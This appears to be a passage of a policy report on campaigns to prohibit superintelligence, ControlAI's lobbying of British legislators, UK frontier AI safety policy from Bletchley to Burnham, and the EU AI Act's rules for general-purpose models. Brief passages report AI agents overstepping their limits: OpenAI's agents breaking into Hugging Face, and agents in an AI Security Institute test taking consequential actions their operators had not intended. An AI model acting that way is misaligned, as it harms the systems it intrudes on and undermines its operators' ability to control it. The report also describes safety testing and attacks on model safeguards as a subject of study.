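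By September 2026 some politicians had dropped the conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also pause advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

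In one respect, campaigners now ask for less than they did in 2023. The pause they proposed then, on training models more powerful than GPT-4, would have applied to the next model each leading company trained. A prohibition on superintelligence alone would apply to something no company has yet built, so companies could keep training new models until someone decided that one was too close to superintelligence. The prohibition's effect would therefore depend on who makes that decision and how early.

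Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a British bill that would ban systems that can seriously damage national security because they are able to circumvent or displace the human authorities responsible for it. Nobody can test a system for that ability before the system exists, so the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting precursors to such systems. Most of the practical dispute would be about those precursors.

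Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that such a ban should be easier to negotiate than most because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026). This reasoning holds for governments that believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but a government that expects to control its own, or fears that a rival will, has a reason to keep developing it.

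### What followed

In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) reviewed the first year after the letter for the institute and conceded that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Altman did say in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had incorporated the AI company xAI two weeks before the letter was published.

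Aguirre pointed instead to new government action: the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government. The letter may have added urgency to all three, but the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT had alarmed governments before the institute published the letter. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

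The extinction-risk statement came out on 30 May 2023, and about a week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit. The timing suggests that the statement influenced him, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had met him on 24 May to discuss AI risks and later signed the statement.

Less than four weeks before the red-lines deadline, governments have not reached an agreement. The UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, but UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* traces the UN's mandate for AI governance work to agreements that states made in 2024, before the red-lines campaign began.

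The two bills of September 2026 match the Statement on Superintelligence more closely than any other proposal matches an earlier statement, but nobody has shown that the statement caused either bill. ControlAI, which drafted the British bill, had been lobbying parliamentarians since December 2024, ten months before the statement. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the bills with growing fear of systems escaping human control. The statement may still have made "prohibition" a familiar word.

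The Pro-Human declaration is the hardest to credit with particular laws, because it covers so many issues that some of its principles were bound to advance anyway. California, for example, adopted rules for companion chatbots in October 2025, five months before the declaration.

### The organisations behind the campaigns

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has the largest platform of these groups. By 2024 it had more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and a very large cryptocurrency donation in 2021 had given it more money than most campaigns ever have. For years it mainly organised letters and conferences and gave research grants. In February 2026 it moved into mass advertising with Protect What's Human, a campaign with a budget of up to $8 million that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches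 Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The advertisements are about jobs, children and the dignity of work.

CAIS relies on expertise more than on membership. It publishes research and a newsletter, and its political arm co-sponsored a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presents the superintelligence statement as building on earlier letters, including CAIS's own from 2023.

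PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, relies mainly on volunteers, who write to politicians and hold legal demonstrations. It wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that they are safe. StopAI, a smaller group formed around San Francisco in 2024, wants a permanent ban. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, expecting to be arrested. Like the suffragettes, StopAI uses civil disobedience, but it has far fewer members than they had.

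None of these groups can claim to speak for a large membership. Unions and churches, which can, added their support in 2026. From 26 to 28 January the institute gathered people in New Orleans to agree on the Pro-Human declaration. According to The Verge Today, the roughly 90 guests included church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and supporters of President Trump, and they did not know who else was coming until they walked in. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers (about 1.8 million members), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!.

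Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation also endorsed the declaration. In 2023 she had argued that the danger came from the corporations controlling AI, and that talk of machines taking over was a distraction. The declaration accommodated her view by condemning monopolies and bailouts as well as superintelligence.

The partners still want different things. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes with a supplementary statement from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The statement lists eight policies, including collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. None of them mentions superintelligence. A legislator could satisfy much of this coalition without limiting frontier models, and might find that easier than limiting them.

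### ControlAI and the legislators

ControlAI, a London nonprofit, took a narrower approach. It began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing contacts. Its staff explain extinction risk in a private briefing, ask the politician to sign a public statement, and later ask for a speech, an amendment or a bill. Andrea Miotti, the founder, hopes eventually to assemble a coalition of countries that would treat superintelligence as a threat like nuclear weapons and enforce a ban through inspections and sanctions. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, argues that governments will not accept the burdens of such an effort unless officials first understand the danger.

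The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff as members. Most of their figures come from ControlAI.

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI reported 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on the British parliamentary campaign. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, about half of them in each House, and 32 in devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent over 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only perhaps five to ten signatures.

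The post puts ControlAI's reach at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but this seems to count members of the devolved legislatures among the signatories and not in the total. The 93 signatories at Westminster are a little over 6% of the two Houses. Growth has also slowed. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported more than 100 supporters in December 2025, and by August 2026 ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the British figure as over 125. By then ControlAI also had more than 30 supporters among Canadian lawmakers, and Miotti, Tegmark and Aguirre had testified at hearings in the Canadian parliament.

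The British pledge is more modest than the campaign's name suggests, since it does not call for a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins with the 2023 warnings about extinction, adds that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and urges Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour had made in its 2024 manifesto. This combines grafting with mild shaming, because signatories ask the government only to keep its word. lgonza rates the request as demanding, but it seems less so for Labour MPs who had stood on that manifesto.

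lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at recruiting. Zero Hour, a climate group, took about five and a half years to sign up 246 parliamentarians, though it asked them to support an actual bill. A less flattering comparison is with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in May 2005. It got 412 MPs to sign a motion, a fairly cheap gesture, but the government announced a climate bill within 18 months and Parliament passed it in 2008. Friends of the Earth had some 200,000 letter-writers and a public that already accepted the problem. ControlAI had neither when it began, and after two years it has no government bill.

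ControlAI's pledges have mostly led to parliamentary activity. The group says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. In January 2026 one peer urged ministers to prevent superintelligence on British soil and seek an international prohibition, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. The next month Luciana Berger questioned the government about superintelligence. Lord Leong replied that the government would legislate "where necessary" and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Berger as leading the charge with ControlAI.

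In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the pledge, and 11 co-sponsors tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill that ControlAI had drafted, and three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that they also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government refused to back the bill, and such bills rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found that ministers were still open to narrower measures on national security. In November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had also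 signed the pledge, secured what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, calls the first Commons debate on the subject.

So far, the pledges have produced speeches, an amendment and a bill, but not the binding regulation that signatories asked for. ControlAI has mostly recruited backbenchers, while companies talk to ministers. By lgonza's count, technology department ministers held 314 AI-related meetings with industry and none with ControlAI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, although the group briefed the prime minister's office.

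### Did signatures replace demands?

Organisers defend the letters mainly as a way of making the subject respectable. The declared purpose of the superintelligence statement is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build it. This applies Sunstein's idea of a norm bandwagon. lgonza notes that when ControlAI began, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The 2023 statement helped ControlAI, which could open its pledge with the names of Nobel laureates and company heads who had signed it. Some legislators would probably have been persuaded without it as models became more capable.

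Critics reply that signatures took the place of enforceable demands. The texts partly support this. The extinction-risk statement and the superintelligence statement do not call for regulators, audits, tracking of large computing clusters or legal liability for harm, although the 2023 pause letter did. Executives who signed in May 2023 were credited with candour and continued to build AI. The organisers published detailed proposals separately, beginning with a policy paper in April 2023, but far fewer people read those than saw the headlines.

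Sobel's bill partly answers the critics because it contains offences, penalties and a duty to seek a treaty. More than 70 MPs and peers, about 5% of the two Houses, signed the letter supporting it, compared with 93 who had signed the pledge by May. The two groups may not be the same people, but most of this support remained for a bill that could send developers to prison. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), ControlAI's founder urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

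## The United Kingdom's push on frontier AI safety, 2023 to 2026

The British government that refused to back Sobel's bill had inherited an unusually active record on AI safety. In 2023 Britain held the first international summit on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and set up the first state body to test them. In 2024 Britain and South Korea got sixteen companies to make written safety promises. Britain has passed no frontier safety law that applies to those companies.

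### Why Britain took up the subject

In March 2023, British policy was still to leave AI to existing regulators. A white paper that month set out five general principles and proposed no new legislation, because ministers thought early rules would hold back a young industry. Ten weeks later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety during a visit to Washington.

ChatGPT had worried many governments by then, but Sunak also had people around him who took the warnings seriously. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had written in the *Financial Times* in April against a race to "God-like AI", and in June Sunak made him chair of a new £100 million taskforce on frontier models. Matt Clifford, who ran a company that backs start-ups, and the diplomat Jonathan Black prepared the summit. Henry de Zoete, another entrepreneur, advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. Sunak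 had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May. Campaigners' letters had made the subject respectable, but most of the people who turned it into policy came from the technology business. This may help to explain why the policy relied on companies' cooperation.

Britain had several advantages as the host of an AI safety summit. DeepMind has been based in London since 2010, British universities train many AI researchers, and close ties with Washington made it likely that American officials and executives would come. Britain had no vote on the AI Act because it had left the EU, and a summit gave it a role that did not depend on the size of its market. In June 2023, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, although his government had no plans to regulate AI.

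He explained the apparent contradiction in a speech a week before the summit. He argued that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, so governments should first learn to test the models themselves instead of letting companies evaluate their own models.

### Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a "world-first agreement". The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not. They resolved to identify shared risks, study them together and develop policies to address them, though these policies could differ by country. They also said that developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.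 The declaration contains no threshold, prohibition or deadline.

China's signature was the main diplomatic success. Sunak had invited China over the objections of some in his own party. But China did not join the more practical agreement on the second day, in which ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society.

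Britain also started Bengio's scientific report and a series of summits at Bletchley, and both would outlast the meeting. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed the report among the summit's results. According to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023), South Korea was to host a second summit within six months and France another about a year after Bletchley. A series is useful to anyone promoting a norm, because each summit can serve as a deadline for promises made at the one before.

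The guest list drew complaints. More than 100 unions, charities and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, told Sunak that the summit was a missed opportunity. They thought it favoured big technology companies and speculative dangers over the workers and communities that AI was already affecting.

### The institute

Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its mission, quoted in IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The government promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. By October 2026 AISI had over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

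AISI's testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or troubleshooting laboratory work on a pathogen, and measure how far it gets. Other staff attack the model's safeguards to see how long they hold. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan (2026) later relayed this finding to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*.

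AISI needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised early or priority access in June 2023, but no law required them to give it. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and in November they published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

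Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge AISI highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting technical talent to government for less than companies pay. Safety nonprofits around the world use its testing tools, and ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. They also warn that AISI's way of working is under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

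AISI had an accident of its own in the summer of 2026. AI agents in one of its tests, which deliberately gave them internet access, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. The episode was embarrassing for a body that advises others on containment, but publishing the findings set a reasonable example for the companies it tests.

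### Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
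- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds;
- assign responsibility and resources inside the company for keeping these promises;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France;
- report publicly on how it was carrying this out, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit;
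- explain what part outsiders, such as governments, play in the process.

The promise not to develop or deploy a model is a real limit, and American and Chinese companies accepted it in the same text. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, so a company could set them high enough to build almost anything without breaking the promise.

Governments promised less. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes, and on the second day 27 countries and the EU said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risk. China attended but did not sign that statement. The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

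### Paris and a new name

By the Paris summit in February 2025, both Britain and the United States had new governments. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. A British spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

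Critics suspected that Britain was following the United States, whose vice president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation at the summit. Downing Street denied it. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that Britain was undercutting its credibility on safe AI. The official explanation is partly convincing, because the Paris text contained little about catastrophic risks, the focus of the Bletchley summit, and safety researchers also complained about this. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had been proud to sign, also had little practical detail.

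Three days after the summit closed, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as the logical next step for its work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that harms from biased systems would get less attention.

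The change affected work on frontier risks less than the name suggests. AISI went on studying how people might lose control of AI systems, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making those systems follow human intentions. But AISI lost some potential allies, since people who care most about present harms now had even less reason to support it.

### The bill that never came

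Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding regulation only for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, Kyle had said in February that a Labour government would legally require companies to share their test data. The King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's legislative plans, was more cautious. ThePrint reported that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November Kyle said that a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence.

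Ministers never introduced the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they were holding it back to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant at least another year's delay. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no standalone AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). It did contain a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*, 2026).

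There is a practical case for waiting to legislate. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law could reach them mainly through what they sell or do in Britain. A company that resented the law might also stop giving AISI early access to its models. But this second reason will remain as long as access depends on goodwill, which it will until Britain legislates.

### Burnham changes the tone

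Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026, around the time that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were reporting incidents with AI agents. In his September statement, Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biological risks from AI and one on responding to incidents involving agents.

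By October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". In his speech at Imperial College London, he compared the moment with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect children had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is awkward because the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI, despite having far more experts, has no right to enter any company's premises.

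The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the bill closest to becoming law, would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to protect themselves and to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) raised the possibility of extending the bill and the rules around it to AI systems that evade human oversight, and of having near misses reported. Even so, the bill's main duties would fall on the organisations that an escaped agent might attack, not on the company that trained the agent.

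On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in British AI safety rules. For example, the government cannot demand access to a model, require developers to report incidents or halt a deployment. The committee recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it will chair the G20 group of large economies.

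On 27 November someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions' computers, apparently with the help of AI tools. Two days later AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed how uncertain they were. De Zoete had previously advised Sunak. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs and credited Sunak with founding AISI (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026).

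Burnham then proposed four principles as the basis for a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where the G20 will meet in November 2027:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

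*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that the Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not announce a frontier AI bill.

Burnham had reached this position much as Sunak had. He spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing. At the hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham then told MPs that people in the laboratories thought intervention was needed.

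Britain has been slower to commit itself internationally than its role at Bletchley would suggest. Prime Minister Burnham was not among the leaders listed on 21 September in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Others could endorse the text later, but he does not appear to have done so. On 9 November he signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which cites both the Call and the Seoul commitments as groundwork.

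### What Britain built

Testing has been the most durable part of the UK's push. In 2022 no government examined frontier models before release. By 2026 AISI was evaluating the latest ones, after work with their developers and the US government. The testing continued through two changes of prime minister and a change of governing party. Other countries copied the institute, and their network still exists, although it has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The summits also continued but drifted from their original subject. Bletchley hosted a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit and New Delhi, in February 2026, an "impact" summit.

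Britain established a norm that governments should examine frontier models before release, but it did not settle what should happen if they find problems. AISI can tell a developer about a serious danger, but the developer decides what to do about it. Britain might have found it easier to turn the companies' promises into law in late 2024, when Kyle was preparing to do so, than after two years of reassuring them.

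British persuasion alone will not secure Burnham's compact. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global safeguards but needs the support of the United States and China. Companies remain easier to recruit than governments. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the ten voluntary Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles had called in Scotland two months earlier, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

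## The dispute over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The European Union put duties on frontier developers into law, while Britain kept postponing such a step. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had not planned this when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, and left most other software alone. The strict requirements did not apply to a general-purpose AI model, the Act's later term for a model that can perform many distinct tasks, because such a model has no particular use. If a bank used one to decide who got a loan, the bank had to make the system comply, although only the developer knew what had gone into the model.

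### Who objected to the gap

The Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 and published its first position paper on the Act that August. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) made the case more fully. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had surprised its developers by learning to write simple programs. Researchers had found that such models could produce extremist text, show bias against Muslims and leak personal data. Since hundreds of products might run on one model, a single flaw could spread to all of them. The paper's most alarming example was a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide, but the person was a tester playing a patient, which made the example weaker than it sounded.

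The institute also drafted articles that legislators could copy into the law, which would require developers to assess foreseeable misuse, register their models and have an outside body check them before sale. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico report, describes a team of three that had won several arguments against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss, found them pragmatic and technically competent, though sometimes too worried about technology.

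By December 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, had agreed that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. It left the Commission to decide which requirements. A developer could avoid them by stating in the instructions that customers must not use the system for high-risk purposes, provided the developer had no good reason to expect misuse.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, general-purpose AI was no longer an obscure subject. In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that letting developers disclaim responsibility would create a loophole. They said that bias and memorised private data are in the model itself, where customers can neither inspect nor repair them. The document had 57 signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts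 say GPAI poses serious risk*. Timnit Gebru had just rejected the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, but the two camps agreed that developers should have their own duties, which made the demand harder to dismiss as science fiction. The same month, 12 MEPs called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023).

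Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed in March to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. In June Parliament adopted a milder rule, Article 28b, which required developers of "foundation models", roughly the same as general-purpose models, to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributes the change to lobbying. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence, found that MEPs had registered 67 meetings on AI in March, the busiest month of the year. The timing fits, but Voss's objection that the proposal would cover many harmless activities did not depend on lobbying.

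### The paper of November 2023

The Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Freedom of information requests in Sweden have since revealed some of what companies sent to governments. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta supplied a 134-page table in the negotiators' format, with its preferred wording in the column for the final agreement.

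In October the negotiators considered a top tier for the most capable models, with external audits. On 13 October, four days before the plan became public, Microsoft asked for rules on that category only, which suggests that somebody had told it about the plan. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier.

The serious threat came from the French and German governments, which said in November that they wanted no binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out. Zenner told the IAPP, in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, that the Act's chances at that moment had looked like 10% at best. The two governments, joined by Italy, then circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would have to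 publish a model card describing each model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Developers would not be punished at first for breaking the code, but could be if they did so repeatedly. The paper opposed having two tiers and argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology.

All three governments wanted European companies that could compete with American ones. France had Mistral, which was seven months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, whose backers included SAP and Bosch (Fortune, 2023). Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more regulation of AI in 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. It also reports that O helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage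 Europe's competitiveness.

These records establish access, but influence is harder to prove. Aleph Alpha's lobby papers argued for regulating applications rather than models, and the German government took up the same argument. But Microsoft had also made it in March 2023, and OpenAI had made it before ChatGPT's release, as did 15 industry associations in a statement led by CCIA Europe. Because so many groups made the same argument, its wording does not show whether the ministers got it from one of them or reached it on their own.

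Within days, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnes Callamard, accused the three governments of endangering the law, and a group of AI experts warned Berlin that an Act without foundation models would be a historic failure. Parliament's refusal to continue negotiating probably mattered more, because the Council could not pass the Act alone. The Commission offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks.

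| Text | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | Almost none, unless they adapted a model for a high-risk use |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements, to be specified later, with an exit by disclaimer |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Address foreseeable risks; for generative models, also label output and summarise copyrighted training data |
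| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Publish a model card, with no penalties at first |
| Final deal, December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for nearly all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most capable; fines |

Corporate Europe Observatory called the result a major victory for Big Tech, and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called it "perfectly manageable". Parliament lost its required checks on fundamental rights. But the Act has two tiers and penalties, although the three governments had opposed the tiers and wanted to put off the penalties. Compared with the 2021 draft, the campaigners got most of what they had argued for.

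### The two tiers

Every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. The second tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must also run tests that include deliberate attacks on the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

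The Act presumes that a model belongs in the second tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two compute the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to correct it.

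Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations is 10% below the threshold of 10^25 for the Act's second tier. But the Act counts all the computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If the developer uses another 1.5 × 10^24 operations for those, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model is not capable enough to belong in the second tier. The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into that tier.

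The Act's threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's abilities, and better methods keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation. The threshold has also come to cover more models as the industry has grown. Corporate Europe Observatory believed in early 2024 that only GPT-4 was above it, while the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025. Still, developers can work out before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, which they could not do with the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4".

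### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk, leaving that to a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had earlier signed appeals for limits on advanced AI.

Nearly 400 organisations took part, but on very different terms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, found that model developers had their own workshops with the experts. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Everyone else attended crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted on which ones officials should answer and reacted to the speakers with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them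 only minor changes were still possible. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the developers, which was true only in terms of numbers.

The clearest documentary evidence of influence in this dispute concerns discrimination. The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which companies had to assess, and additional ones, which they could merely consider. Google and Microsoft each asked the drafters, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list, and the third draft did so. The drafters may have had reasons of their own, since the Act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities and much simpler software can discriminate. Still, no one can point to comparable evidence of influence for the November 2023 paper.

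Groups that feared catastrophe gained more from the final Code than groups that defended rights. It makes companies assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* records complaints that the third draft had retreated from outside evaluation as the default. The Future of Life Institute's entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2025) lists only one aim for the Code, which is to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. The final text requires this unless the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe, or the company looks for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The second exception could excuse companies from much of this testing.

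The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, two months late, according to Paul, Weiss's *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha signed within weeks. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and convince the Commission of its compliance in some other way, so refusing has limited value.

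### Enforcement and the omnibus

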